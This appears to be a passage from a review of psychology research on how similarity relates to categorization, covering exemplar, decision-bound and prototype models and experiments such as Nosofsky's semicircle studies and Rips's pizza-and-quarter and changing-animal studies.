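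If each candidate category counts as a feature, Tenenbaum and Griffiths's result is a version of the ratio model, which Tversky had offered as an alternative to the contrast model. The ratio model divides the weight of the shared features by the sum of that weight, α times the weight of one item's unshared features, and β times the weight of the other's. In Tenenbaum and Griffiths's version, only the known item's unshared features count, and pairs fall in the same order as in the contrast model with the corresponding weights. With the earlier numbers, and every feature equally probable, the chance of generalizing from a to b is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and from b to a it is 4/(4 + 3), or about 0.57.

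Tenenbaum and Griffiths's derivation gives a reason for an asymmetry that Tversky had assumed. The direction of the asymmetry matches his experiments if people judging how similar a is to b imagine extending a's properties to b. Tenenbaum and Griffiths left open whether people do this, the reverse, or some mixture. A commentary on their article objected that similarity cannot simply come from probabilities over hypotheses, because people often arrive at the hypotheses by comparing two things. The derivation does not explain where these hypotheses, which are the candidate categories, come from.

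If 60, 30 and 50 are healthy levels of a hormone, 47 is probably healthy too, and 80 is more doubtful. If the same numbers are examples of a mathematical rule, 80 is a better guess than 47 because it is a multiple of ten. A single distance between numbers could not give both answers, because the plausible categories differ between the two cases.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths also assumed that examples are usually drawn from the category itself. Each example that fits both a small category and a large one then makes the small one more probable relative to the large one. If an interval of length 10 and one of length 20 are equally probable beforehand, the longer is half as probable as the shorter after one such example and an eighth as probable after three. More examples within the same range should therefore make people more cautious about generalizing beyond it. A model that adds up similarity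 to each known example does not naturally behave like this, since extra examples can only increase the total.

*Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* (Gluck, 1991) also connects features with distances, by showing that a network coding features and pairs of features generalizes roughly as Shepard's law predicts. This is partly because the number of matching features and pairs drops most with the first difference between two items and less with each one after that. Two items that share all four features also share six pairs, making ten matches, while items that share three, two or one have six, three or one matches.

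### What is left to experiment

A plain distance is symmetric, so it cannot produce a reliable asymmetry in similarity judgements, whatever its dimensions. But the metric axioms alone rule out very little. Tversky points out that they are satisfied by a distance of 0 between identical items and 1 between all others, though such a distance would be useless for predicting categories. Tests of the contrast model have a similar limitation, because experimenters must choose the features before testing how people combine them.

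Maps are still useful despite these violations. Tversky and Gati describe their effects as "relatively small" and compare a Euclidean map to a surveyor's use of plane geometry, which works well over short distances although the earth is round. Whether the approximation is good enough for categories depends on how close the items are to a boundary. An error of half a point on a 20-point scale could easily cause a jug to be classified as a bottle, though not a car as a tree.

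The largest gap in the case for a shared metric is that two tasks can both follow Shepard's exponential law while relying on different metrics. Marjieh and colleagues built separate maps from the similarity ratings and from the answers about enzymes, and the law held for both tasks. But the two sets of judgements correlated at only .71 for animals, .55 for fruits and .36 for vegetables. Each pair had about nine ratings per task, so chance accounts for some of the mismatch. Even so, people's judgements of which vegetables are close together differed between the tasks.

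## Predicting categories from confusions between items

Using a map built from one task to predict people's answers in another is a stricter test than comparing two sets of judgements. Most such studies start with an identification task, in which every item has its own name. The researchers record which items people mistake for each other, divide the same items into categories, and test whether the mistakes predict how people categorise them.

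### Six ways to divide eight shapes

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the classic study in 1961. Each of their eight items was square or triangular, large or small, and black or white. Shepard recalls in *Carl Iver Hovland*, a memoir of his former teacher, that the study combined two projects. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Shepard and Jenkins had people learn by trial and error which of two responses was correct for each item. At Yale, Hovland and two assistants showed people both groups of four items at once, measured how quickly and accurately people could rebuild the groups from memory, and recorded how people described the rule behind each grouping.

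There are only six basically different ways to divide the eight items into two groups of four. Every other division is one of these six with the dimensions or their values swapped.

The mapping hypothesis is the simplest way to predict category errors from confusions between items. It assumes that people identify an item and then give the category that goes with its name. Mistaking one item for another therefore causes a category error only if the two belong to different categories. Someone who takes a large black square for a small one will still answer correctly if the categories are black and white. The predicted chance of a category error is the sum of the chances of mistaking the item for each member of the other category.

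Suppose, with invented numbers, that people mistake an item for each of the three items that differ from it in one respect 11.6% of the time, for each of the three that differ in two respects 2.3% of the time, and for the one that differs in all three 0.5% of the time. In Type I, where the groups might be black and white, the other group contains one item that differs in one respect, two that differ in two, and the one that differs in all three. The predicted error rate is therefore 11.6 + 2 × 2.3 + 0.5, or about 17%. Adding the rates in the same way gives an average for each of the other types.

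| Type | How the groups differ | Predicted errors | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One dimension decides, such as black against white | 17% | Easiest |
| II | Two dimensions decide together, such as black triangles and white squares against the rest | 28% | Second easiest |
| III | All three matter, and two of them each sort three items in four correctly | 22% | Harder than Type II |
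| IV | All three matter, and each sorts three items in four correctly | 21% | About the same as Type III |
| V | All three matter, but only one sorts three items in four correctly | 27% | About the same as Type III |
| VI | Changing any one feature moves an item to the other group | 35% | Hardest |

The mapping hypothesis fails on Type II, which people learned more easily than Types III, IV and V. It predicts more errors on Type II than on those types, whatever the exact confusion rates, as long as people confuse items less often the more they differ. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that people attend selectively. In the Type II example, someone who ignores size has only four kinds of item to distinguish, whereas Types III to V require attention to all three dimensions.

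Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang reported in 1963 that the hypothesis does better with colours that differ in brightness and saturation, two dimensions that people find hard to attend to separately. When later researchers repeated the six problems with colours, Type II lost its advantage. Confusions between items can therefore predict categories fairly directly, but mainly when people cannot ignore a dimension.

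### The generalized context model

In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an exemplar model, in which people categorize an item by its similarity to remembered members of each category. Robert Nosofsky of Indiana University extended it to continuous dimensions such as size and angle, and called the result the generalized context model. Its prediction for a new item takes four steps:

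1. Compute the distance from the new item i to each remembered member j, using an attention weight wₘ for each dimension m. The formula is d(i, j) = (Σ wₘ|xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|^r)^(1/r), and the weights add up to 1.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, s(i, j) = exp(−c·d(i, j)^p). The scale c sets how quickly similarity falls. With p = 1 this is Shepard's exponential law, and with p = 2 it is a Gaussian curve.
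3. Add up the item's similarities to all the remembered members of each category.
4. Divide the sum for category A by the total for all categories. The result is the probability that the person answers "A", although researchers can also allow for a bias towards one answer.

Suppose three semicircles have coordinates for angle and size. Semicircle X lies at (0, 1.2), the only remembered member of category A lies at (2, 1), and the only remembered member of category B lies at (0, 0). Suppose also that distance is Euclidean and that similarity is a Gaussian function of distance with a scale of 1.

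With equal weights, the squared distance from X to A is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 2.02, and from X to B, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.72. The similarities are exp(−2.02), or 0.13, and exp(−0.72), or 0.49. The probability of answering "A" is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.49), or about 0.21. If the person gives all the weight to size, the squared distances become 0.04 and 1.44, the similarities become 0.96 and 0.24, and the probability rises to about 0.80.

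The most likely answer has changed from B to A because the category boundary has moved, while the items have stayed in place. With equal weights, the boundary is the sloping line size = 2.5 − 2 × angle. With all the weight on size, it is a flat line at size 0.5. X crosses to A's side once the weight on angle drops below about 0.26.

Because the model adds up similarities, the number of members in each category also matters. If category B had a second member at (0, 2.4), the 0.80 would fall to 0.67, even though A would still be by far the closest item to X when only size counts.

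Identification is the special case in which every item is its own category. The formula then gives the probability of mistaking one item for another, and adding those probabilities over the members of a category gives the category prediction. This works exactly if people remember every item, have no bias, and use the same weights and scale in both tasks. The mapping hypothesis is therefore the generalized context model with all parameters held fixed between tasks. In this model, the fixed-metric and reweighting views differ mostly in whether the weights change.

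A change in the weights is enough to explain Type II. The invented confusion rates above come from a version of the model in which distance is city-block, similarity is exponential, and each difference between two items multiplies their similarity by 0.2. With equal weights, the predicted error rate is 28% for Type II and 21% for Type IV. If people ignore size and split the same total weight between shape and colour, the rate for Type II falls to 15%. Ignoring a dimension can't help in the same way with Type IV, because all three dimensions carry useful information.

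### The semicircle experiments

In 1986 Nosofsky tested the model on two people, who each completed more than 12,000 trials. The items were 16 semicircles in four sizes, each with a radial line at one of four angles. Both people first learned to identify the semicircles individually. The map built from their confusions explained 99% of the variance in their identification answers.

The same people then learned four pairs of categories. In each case they trained on eight of the semicircles and later categorized all 16:

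- Size: small semicircles against large ones.
- Criss-cross: small semicircles with large angles and large ones with small angles, against the opposite combinations.
- Interior-exterior: middling sizes and angles against extreme ones.
- Diagonal: semicircles on either side of a slanting line through the map.

Using the map from identification, the model explained 96.6% of the variance in one person's category answers and 93.7% in the other's, across all four structures combined. When only size mattered, both people had apparently learned to ignore angle almost completely, since the best-fitting weight on angle was 0.000 for one and 0.089 for the other.

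The model fitted the interior-exterior categories much less well. Nosofsky suggested that people had mentally added their own members to the categories. The eight untrained semicircles appeared many times during testing without feedback, so someone who decided early that one of them belonged to category A might later have treated it as a remembered member of A. Adding such inferred members to the model raised the explained variance to 98.4% and 97.1%. The explanation is plausible for people who saw the same few shapes thousands of times, but Nosofsky later conceded that it greatly reduced the power of the theory.

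Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, avoided the problem by showing each untrained semicircle only twice, near the end. The semicircles were of the same kind, with slightly different sizes and angles, and each of the 308 students did only one task. Students made many errors because neighbouring sizes differed by less than a third of a millimetre, neighbouring angles differed by 4 degrees, and each semicircle appeared for only 150 milliseconds in the test phases. They counted as good enough at identification if they got 20% of the answers right, compared with 6.25% by guessing.

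The identification map had two dimensions, which matched size and angle even though the fitting program was free to find others. A Gaussian curve with Euclidean distance explained 96.0% of the variance in a simplified version of the map, while other combinations of curve and distance explained 88% to 91%. Letting all the positions in the map vary raised the variance explained from 96.0% to 97.0%. Nosofsky then kept the map fixed and adjusted only the scale, one attention weight and the bias for each category task. The angle categories replaced the interior-exterior ones.

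| Categories | Weight on angle | Variance explained with this weight | Variance explained with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Criss-cross | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Diagonal | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

Even with equal weights, the map explained at least 83% of the variance, so confusions alone predict categorization well. But the prediction was far off for one untrained semicircle in the angle task, which had the largest size and the second-lowest angle. Its closest training example was just as large but had a slightly higher angle, and belonged to the high-angle category. People put the untrained semicircle in the low-angle category 57% of the time. The model predicts 18% with equal weights and 56% with nearly all the weight on angle.

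The raw confusions give a similar result without any model. In the identification task, people mistook this semicircle for one of the low-angle training examples 35 times and for one of the high-angle ones 78 times. If people categorized it in the same proportions, they would call it low-angle only 31% of the time. A fixed metric would therefore leave it on the wrong side of the boundary.

### One map and different decisions

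People can make different decisions from the same similarities. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky proposes that categorization depends on an item's similarity to one category relative to the others, while recognition, or judging whether one has seen an item before, depends on its total similarity to everything in memory.

In an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, participants learned to tell which of two clubs imaginary people belonged to from their age, education and marital status. The description most typical of each club never appeared during training. Participants were still most confident about which club these typical descriptions belonged to, but they were most confident of having seen some other descriptions that had appeared often. Some psychologists concluded that people must store abstract information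 about a category as well as information about its members.

The exemplar model can reproduce both results with a single adjustable number, which sets how much each mismatch reduces similarity. A frequent description had a total similarity of 14.9 to everything in memory, compared with 5.5 for the typical description of the same club. But the model gives the typical description an 86.5% chance of belonging to that club and the frequent one only 78%. Across all the descriptions, the model's predictions had rank correlations of .95 with people's category ratings and .94 with their recognition ratings. People found one description, which had a feature that ruled out both clubs, far more familiar than the model predicted.

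Larger categories can also make patterns easier to categorize but harder to recognize. Julie Omohundro taught people three categories of dot patterns, with 4, 8 and 12 members, and tested them a week later. They categorized 85% of the patterns correctly in the smallest category and 90% in the largest. But they picked out a pattern they had seen from two new ones 58% of the time with the smallest category and only 43% with the largest. More members give a pattern more support for its category, but also make a new pattern near the middle of the category feel familiar. Nosofsky's simulations reproduced both trends using the same similarities.

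These comparisons are with memory, not similarity ratings, but they show that two tasks can order items differently while relying on one metric, provided that people combine the similarities differently in each task. Rating one pair of items and choosing between two whole categories may well differ in this way.

All of these experimenters taught people the categories. Clapper, Appel and Alvarez instead had people make up their own labels for unfamiliar objects. There were no right answers, so feedback could not teach people which dimensions to attend to. The researchers also tested predictions about selective attention, correlated features and the number of examples in a category, and they take the results as a sign that models like Nosofsky's may extend to categories that people form for themselves. But because the same person compares the objects and decides where the categories are, a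 link between dissimilarity and shared labels is less surprising in this task than in an experiment where the researcher sets the boundary in advance.

### How much do the fits prove?

The semicircle experiments link categories to confusions between items, which are not the same as judged similarity. People who glimpse two shapes that differ by a fraction of a millimetre confuse them because they cannot see the difference. But people can also judge how similar a milk jug and a juice container are, although nobody confuses the two. Nosofsky questions whether direct ratings are a good measure of the similarity that people use in categorizing. If they are not, a mismatch between ratings and categories does not count against his model. However, the model's success in predicting categories from confusions is then also weak evidence that ratings and categories share a metric, because the model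 might be right about a kind of similarity that ratings do not capture.

The choice of participants probably improved the fits. Nosofsky analysed only students who performed fairly well, to exclude people who had misunderstood the task or were not trying. This left 41 of 83 people in the angle task, partly because the angle group had received less training than the criss-cross and diagonal groups. The excluded students may have been using the wrong dimension or no consistent strategy, and the results do not show which.

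A high percentage of explained variance can hide large errors on single items. In the size task, the model with equal weights explained 97.0% of the variance, but it predicted that people would put one untrained semicircle in the small category 48% of the time. They did so 31% of the time, which is what the model predicted when the weight was free to vary. Almost any model will get many of the sixteen items right, so the few near a boundary are more informative than the total.

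The weights came from fitting the category answers, so the model did not strictly predict those answers from confusions. It used only one weight, one scale and one bias to fit 16 response rates in each task. In the size and angle tasks, anyone could have predicted which dimension would get more weight. In the criss-cross task, both dimensions matter equally, but the best-fitting weight on angle was 0.80. Nosofsky did not expect this, and suggests that people in the identification task had paid more attention to size, perhaps because they had to report it before angle. This may be correct, because the weights measure attention only relative to the identification task, but Nosofsky proposed it after seeing the result.

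Yearsley and colleagues objected that reweighting explains little unless something independent determines the weights. One answer is that people learn to distribute their attention in the way that produces the fewest errors. A researcher can compute these weights from the categories, without using anyone's answers. Later versions of the exemplar model also learn the weights by adjusting them after each error. It would therefore count against the reweighting view if people who had mastered a category defined by size still gave much weight to angle.

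Inferred members are harder to constrain, because a researcher who can add remembered items wherever the fit is poor can produce almost any boundary. For this reason, the 1989 results are more convincing than the 1986 ones, even though some of the percentages are similar. However, the 1989 results do not cover the interior-exterior categories, which the original model had predicted least well.

### Learning the boundary directly

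F. Gregory Ashby and his colleagues developed a rival account, decision-bound theory, also called general recognition theory. In this theory, people learn which responses go with which regions of psychological space, and they respond to a new item according to the region it falls in, without comparing it with remembered members of a category. For example, someone who has learned the border between bottles and jugs would not need to recall any bottle to classify a new one.

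Ashby's theory assumes that perception is noisy, so the same semicircle produces a slightly different impression each time. People also remember the boundary imperfectly. An item far from the boundary almost always gets the same answer, while one close to it can fall on either side. The boundary usually takes the form

h(x, y) = a₁x² + a₂y² + a₃xy + b₁x + b₂y + k = 0

where x and y are positions on the two dimensions. People answer "A" if h is negative and "B" if it is positive. The boundary is a straight line if the first three coefficients are zero, and a curve otherwise.

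Although the two theories describe different mental processes, they can produce the same boundary. Nosofsky gives the proof. Suppose the impressions of each remembered item j follow a bell curve around its position μⱼ, with variance σₘ² on dimension m. The likelihood that item j caused an impression t is then proportional to

exp(−Σ (tₘ − μⱼₘ)²/(2σₘ²))

If all items are equally common, the most accurate strategy is to add up these likelihoods for the members of each category and choose the category with the larger sum. This is the same sum as in the exemplar model with Gaussian similarity if c·wₘ equals 1/(2σₘ²), so more attention to a dimension corresponds to less noise on it. In the earlier example, a scale of 1 and two weights of 0.5 correspond to a variance of 1 on both dimensions.

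A person could therefore learn the best boundary by practice, without adding up any similarities, and give answers very like those of an exemplar model with perfect memory. To separate the theories, researchers have to study cases where people place the boundary badly. In the exemplar model, people can change the boundary only by changing the weights, the scale or the bias, whereas in decision-bound theory they can bend or shift it directly.

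The theories also differ on what changes between identification and categorization. Ashby and Lee (1991), in *Predicting similarity and categorization from identification*, argued that the psychological space can stay the same in both tasks while people use different boundaries. They defended this position against Nosofsky and Smith in *On the relationship among identification, similarity, and categorization* (1992). Identifying 16 semicircles requires boundaries around each one, but categorizing them by size requires only one line across the space. Someone who uses that line ignores angle, even though distances along the angle dimension stay the same.

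In *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, Maddox and Ashby (1993) tested this idea on the data from Nosofsky's two original participants. They used the same identification maps and assumed equal noise on both dimensions, so their model could not stretch the space. They compared the models on a score that falls as the fit improves and rises by two points for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The table gives the generalized context model's score and the better of the two boundary models' scores, straight or curved.

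| Categories | Person 1: exemplar model | Person 1: decision bound | Person 2: exemplar model | Person 2: decision bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 70.4 | 73.4 | 102.6 | 97.6 |
| Criss-cross | 208.3 | 112.3 | 275.8 | 119.2 |
| Interior-exterior | 247.7 | 135.6 | 231.3 | 111.6 |
| Diagonal | 131.9 | 110.5 | 130.3 | 103.4 |

The decision-bound model fitted better in seven of the eight cases. The size row matters most to the question of a shared metric, because it contains the clearest evidence that attention stretches the space. The two models fitted that row about equally well, so the near-zero weights on angle in the 1986 study do not establish that distances changed between the tasks.

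The interior-exterior row shows where the exemplar model fails. Four training items lay around the outside of the map, at about the same distance from the middle category, so the model predicted similar accuracy for all of them. People classified three of these items correctly about 72% of the time, but the fourth only 50% of the time. For that fourth item, the exemplar model predicted 72%, while the decision-bound model predicted 51% because its best-fitting curve passed almost through the item.

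In the criss-cross task, the exemplar model could not match people's responses to both the untrained items and four training items near the centre. People put untrained items with their nearest neighbours about three-quarters of the time. But the closest training neighbours of each central item were two members of the other category, so giving near neighbours enough weight to match this rate also made the model predict poor accuracy on those four items. It predicted 55.5% correct, compared with 65.5% for the decision-bound model and 67.5% for people.

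These comparisons favour decision bounds, but not by as much as the scores suggest. A curve with five adjustable coefficients is more flexible than one attention weight, and a penalty of two points per parameter is mild. The standard exemplar model in the table also lacks the inferred members that had improved Nosofsky's own fits. In addition, the theory does not predict which curve people will use. Maddox and Ashby calculate that neither a line nor a simple curve would be the best strategy for these categories, and suggest that people use such boundaries out of habit, because they suit many natural categories.

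Maddox and Ashby also analysed five experiments with much larger categories, in which people categorized rectangles or circles drawn at random from two overlapping distributions. Where the best boundary was a straight line, a linear decision bound gave the best fit for 8 of 12 people. Its average score was 174.0 (lower is better), compared with 198.1 for the generalized context model. But an exemplar model with one more parameter scored 176.7, nearly as good as the linear bound.

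That extra number, γ, is a power applied to the summed similarities before the choice. In the example with X, A and B, giving all the weight to size produced an "A" answer 80% of the time, and γ = 3 raises that to 98.5% with the same similarities. The boundary stays where it was, but answers change more abruptly across it. Most of the generalized context model's disadvantage in these experiments therefore came from its choice rule, not its account of similarity. When the best boundary was curved, decision-bound models kept a clearer lead and fit best for 16 of 24 people in their last session.

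However, the experiments with random shapes provide little evidence on whether the two tasks share a metric. The supply of shapes was unlimited, so the researchers could not collect confusions between all of them and instead assumed that psychological positions follow from physical measurements. Only the semicircle data connect the two tasks.

Decision-bound models did best for individual people with a lot of practice. Maddox and Ashby regard Nosofsky's 1989 data, which average many briefly trained students, as a less suitable test of their theory. Averaging can hide the differences between the theories. If each student has a sharp boundary in a slightly different place, the group's answers will change gradually from one category to the other, much as they would if everyone were adding up similarities.

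Later disputes followed a similar pattern. In a 1998 experiment by Ashby and colleagues, the best boundary was a sloping line, but all five participants used a line closer to a simple rule on one dimension. The researchers attributed this to a verbal system biased towards such rules, and argued that exemplar models could not predict the result. Exemplar theorists replied that people should give more weight to the more useful dimension, which tilts the boundary in the same direction. The tilt alone therefore could not show whether people used a rule or a reweighted distance.

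If decision-bound theory is right, similarity judgements and categories could depend on the same map, but working out the boundary would require knowing what the person had learned about the regions as well as the distances. This is compatible with a fixed metric in the sense that the distances stay the same, but not with the stronger claim that the distances determine the categories. It also differs from the extra-information view, because people learn where to divide the map and need no facts about the items beyond their positions on it.

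## Experiments in which similarity and category judgements disagree

The semicircle experiments predict categories from confusions, so they don't include direct judgements of similarity. Other researchers have asked people both which category an item is more similar to and which it belongs to. If people always choose the category that an item most resembles, no single fixed order of similarity can explain why they find an item more similar to B but place it in A.

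But people may not choose that way. In some prototype models, an item belongs to a category if its similarity to the prototype passes a threshold, which can differ between categories. To use invented numbers, an object might have a similarity of 0.4 to quarters and 0.3 to pizzas. If the threshold is 0.8 for quarters and 0.2 for pizzas, people should call the object a pizza even though it is more similar to quarters.

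Comparing two items with one category is a stricter test, because the same threshold applies to both items. If people rate whales as more similar to fish than lampreys are, but call lampreys fish more often, a threshold cannot explain the disagreement. Competition between categories still could, since people may call whales mammals instead.

### Pizzas, quarters and a bird that became an insect

Lance Rips published the best-known of these experiments in 1989. He asked people to think of the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they could, and then of a round object halfway between the two in diameter. For someone who answered 1 inch and 5 inches, the object was 3 inches across. Rips used several such pairs, each with one category of fixed size, like quarters, and one of variable size, like pizzas. When one group judged which category the object belonged to, 63% of choices favoured the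 variable category. When a second group judged which category it was more similar to, 69% favoured the fixed one. A third group judged which category it was more typical of, and 54% chose the fixed one.

It is sensible to judge the 3-inch object more similar to a quarter and still categorise it as a pizza. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, point out that the object differs by 2 inches from every quarter, but by more than 2 inches from all except the smallest pizzas, so on average it is closer to quarters. But people also know that the law fixes the size of a quarter, whereas a 3-inch pizza is only unusual.

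In another experiment, Rips's participants read about an animal that started out resembling a bird and ended up looking and behaving like an insect. In one version, toxic waste caused the change, and the animal later mated with one of its original kind and had bird-like young. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), people rated its typicality at about 7.1 and its similarity nearly the same, but they rated its likely category at about 4.5, slightly on the bird side. In the other version, bird-like young called sorps naturally matured into insect-like adults called doons. People rated a sorp as more typical of a bird (3.2) but slightly more likely to be an insect (5.8).

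Hampton (1998) argues in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* that different thresholds could explain the pizza result, but he concedes that they cannot explain the animal stories. Both versions of the stories used the same two categories and differed only in the cause of the change.

Other psychologists got similar results by changing an animal's appearance or insides. Frank Keil found that older children, but not younger ones, still called a horse a horse after someone had painted zebra stripes on it. In a study by Barton and Komatsu, people no longer accepted a horse as a horse once its chromosomes had changed, even if it still looked like one.

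In 1993 Rips and Collins showed people graphs of how often different values occurred, such as daily temperatures in a place with cold winters and hot summers. The average might be 55°F, although days near 35°F or 75°F are the most common. People judged 55°F to be more similar than 75°F to the place's temperatures, but less likely to be one of them. An exemplar model predicts the category judgements, because many days are close to 75°F, but not the similarity judgements. Hampton suspects that the graphs prompted people to reason about frequencies, which they may not do when they decide whether something is a chair.

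### Repeating Rips's experiments

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to repeat the pizza experiment in 1994 and at first found no dissociation. Rips had asked people to think aloud, so Smith and Sloman did the same in a second experiment. When the description gave only the object's size, 67% of category choices favoured the variable category, compared with 50% of similarity choices. This difference was weaker than the one Rips had found, because the similarity choices were evenly split.

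The dissociation disappeared when Smith and Sloman added a detail about the round object, such as its silver colour. People then put the object in the fixed category 77% of the time and judged it more similar to that category 74% of the time. Smith and Sloman concluded that people categorize using both necessary features, which every member has, and characteristic features, which are typical of members but not required.

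That conclusion depends on silver being only a characteristic feature of quarters. Smith and Sloman made that judgement themselves, and their participants may have disagreed. A quarter of the wrong colour might be a fake, and a silver pizza is hard to imagine. Mentioning the colour may have given people a second rule at least as strong as the rule about size.

Zachary Estes and Hampton suspected that the questionnaire had produced some of the effect in the animal stories. Rips's participants answered questions about similarity, typicality and category beneath each story, and people asked three questions tend to assume that the experimenter expects different answers. The average category ratings were also close to the middle of the scale, which could mean that people were unsure, answered at random, or split into two groups that gave opposite answers.

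In the version that Estes and Hampton published with Sabrina Simmons in 2007, 32 students judged both typicality and category for 16 changing animals, such as a hummingbird that came to look and act like a bee. The average ratings again showed a dissociation. After an accidental mutation, the animals averaged 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for category, where 10 meant the new kind. But the category average combined 12 students who consistently said that the animal had changed kind with 20 who said that it had not. Only five students followed the pattern Rips expected for both mutation and natural growth. In a 2002 manuscript, Estes and Hampton had counted fewer than 30% of participants as dissociating.

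The dissociation between similarity and category judgements disappeared when different students made each judgement. Of the 32 who judged only the category, 19 consistently assigned the mutated animal to the kind it now resembled, and only eight followed a pattern that kept it in its original kind. In a third experiment, 80% of students judged by appearance and behaviour even though the story described the offspring, and 98% did so when the story didn't mention them.

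Students who went by appearance sometimes also considered what was inside the animal. One argued that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe that had lost its long neck was now more likely to be a camel. Ten of the twelve students who had gone by appearance in the first experiment mentioned offspring or causes at least sometimes. They seem to have treated new behaviour as evidence of a new inner nature, so it is difficult to say that they used similarity while the others used theories.

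### A rule that is easy to miss

In experiments that use stories about impossible animals, nobody knows which features the participants consider necessary. Thibaut, Dupont and Patrick Anselme avoided this problem by inventing the categories. Their items were outline shapes with a large upper part and four small legs. The legs always formed a group of one and a group of three in one category, and two pairs in the other. The grouping of the legs was therefore a necessary feature, but people had to look closely to notice it.

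The upper part was much more conspicuous. Six of the ten training shapes in one category had a mushroom-like top, and six of the ten in the other had an angular top. In the *restricted* condition, neither top appeared in the other category, and the remaining shapes had tops that occurred equally often in both categories. In the *cross-category* condition, one shape in each category had the other category's characteristic top.

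Thibaut and Dupont reported the first experiment in 1997, and the full study with Anselme followed in 2002. Twenty-two students at the University of Liège practised calling the shapes "moffo" or "quipi" until they had gone through the whole set twice without a mistake. They then judged 22 new shapes, ten of which combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. For each shape, students chose the category it belonged to and the category it was more similar to. Half of them did the similarity task first. A student counted as dissociating only if they placed at least nine of the ten mixed shapes in one category while judging them more similar to the other.

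Similarity and category judgements disagreed for ten of the 11 students in the restricted condition, but for only two of the 11 in the cross-category condition. Students in both conditions categorized by the legs, so the difference came from the similarity judgements. The researchers suspected that the exceptions in the cross-category condition had made students stop considering the tops before they could notice which category each top usually went with.

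To test this, the researchers had 22 new students sort all the training shapes into two equal groups before learning the categories. Eighteen sorted by the top, and only two found the rule about the legs. After sorting the shapes and learning the categories, nine of the 11 students in each condition made similarity and category judgements that disagreed. In the table, a rating of 1 means that the mixed shapes went with the category that had the same legs, and a rating of 7 means that they went with the category associated with the same top.

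| Training | Condition | Students who dissociated | Average category rating | Average similarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | Restricted | 10 of 11 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Learning only | Cross-category | 2 of 11 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Sorting, then learning | Restricted | 9 of 11 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Sorting, then learning | Cross-category | 9 of 11 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

This dissociation is much stronger than those with pizzas or birds, and it occurred in most participants. The tops also had no detectable effect on category ratings, which were no higher for shapes with a matching top than for shapes with a neutral one.

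The same students answered both questions, so Estes and Hampton's objection could apply here too. Thibaut and his colleagues replied that students who categorized first all used the legs, while students who judged similarity first all used the tops. But they compared only students who had met the criterion for dissociating, so this result was almost guaranteed. The better reply is that nearly everyone met the criterion in three of the four groups, so selection could have had little effect there.

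A more serious limitation is that the experimenters taught the rule. Students could classify every training shape correctly only by using the legs, and training continued until they did. The experiment shows that people can learn a category that conflicts with their sense of similarity, but not that "bird" or "bottle" is such a category.

### Causes and modified genes

In a 2001 study, Woo-kyoung Ahn and Martin Dennis looked for a dissociation using materials that made each feature's role clear. A target had three features, in which A caused B and B caused C. One alternative shared only the cause, A, with the target, and the other shared both effects, B and C. In the category task, 75% of people matched the target with the alternative that shared the cause, compared with 56% in the similarity task. Different people did the two tasks, so the gap cannot come from people wanting to give different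 answers to the two questions. People gave causes more weight in categorizing, but the preference did not reverse, because more than half chose the alternative that shared the cause in each task.

Braisby (2004), in *Similarity and Categorisation*, used genetically modified foods, which are more realistic than a bird that turns into a bee. Forty psychology students read about salmon, apples, potatoes and chicken bought from a reputable shop. In some cases, the food looked, felt, smelled and tasted right but had none of the genetic properties specific to its kind. In others, it had all those properties but looked, smelled and tasted wrong. Students said whether each food belonged to its category and rated how typical it was.

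Braisby then repeated the experiment with two more groups, asking one to imagine they were sculptors and the other to imagine they were biologists. The scores run from 0 to 4.

| Perspective | Right appearance, wrong genes: typicality | Right appearance, wrong genes: membership | Wrong appearance, right genes: typicality | Wrong appearance, right genes: membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
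| Sculptor | 3.17 | 2.64 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Biologist | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.71 | 2.09 |

Participants given no perspective judged foods that looked right to be more typical than foods with the right genes, but less likely to be members of the category. This is the stricter kind of dissociation, which compares two items against one category, although the difference in membership was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The "sculptors" showed no such reversal, because appearance dominated both judgements. The "biologists" found the two kinds of food equally typical but still preferred the one with the right genes as a member.

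Braisby takes the effect of perspective as evidence that people categorize by similarity once the context is clear, but the individual results support this less well than the averages. In the original group, which was given no perspective, 15 of 40 students gave at least one dissociated pair of answers, and five gave one for all four foods. Among the biologists, 16 of 35 gave at least one dissociated pair, though only one biologist did so for every food.

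Braisby found that category answers took 3.9 seconds on average and typicality ratings 5.1 seconds. This is the opposite of the order expected if, as is sometimes suggested, similarity gives a quick first answer that people overrule when they stop to think. The evidence is weak, because choosing yes or no is probably faster than choosing a point on a seven-point scale.

### Do people categorize by theories?

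Murphy and Medin argued that people choose the category that best explains what they know about a thing, much as a doctor chooses the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. Keil thought that children start by categorizing by similarity and gradually come to use explanations instead. Rips's toxic-waste story fits Murphy and Medin's account well, because the bird-like young suggest that the accident changed only the animal's surface.

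But people often ignore the explanation that a theory should favour. In an experiment by Hampton, participants read about the offspring of two zebras, which looked and behaved just like a horse after being fed a special diet. Only a third agreed that the animal was really a zebra, and only a third agreed that a fruit was an orange if it came from an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon. Hampton allows that some participants may have believed a diet could change an animal's physical nature, in which case they were using a theory, though not one a biologist would accept.

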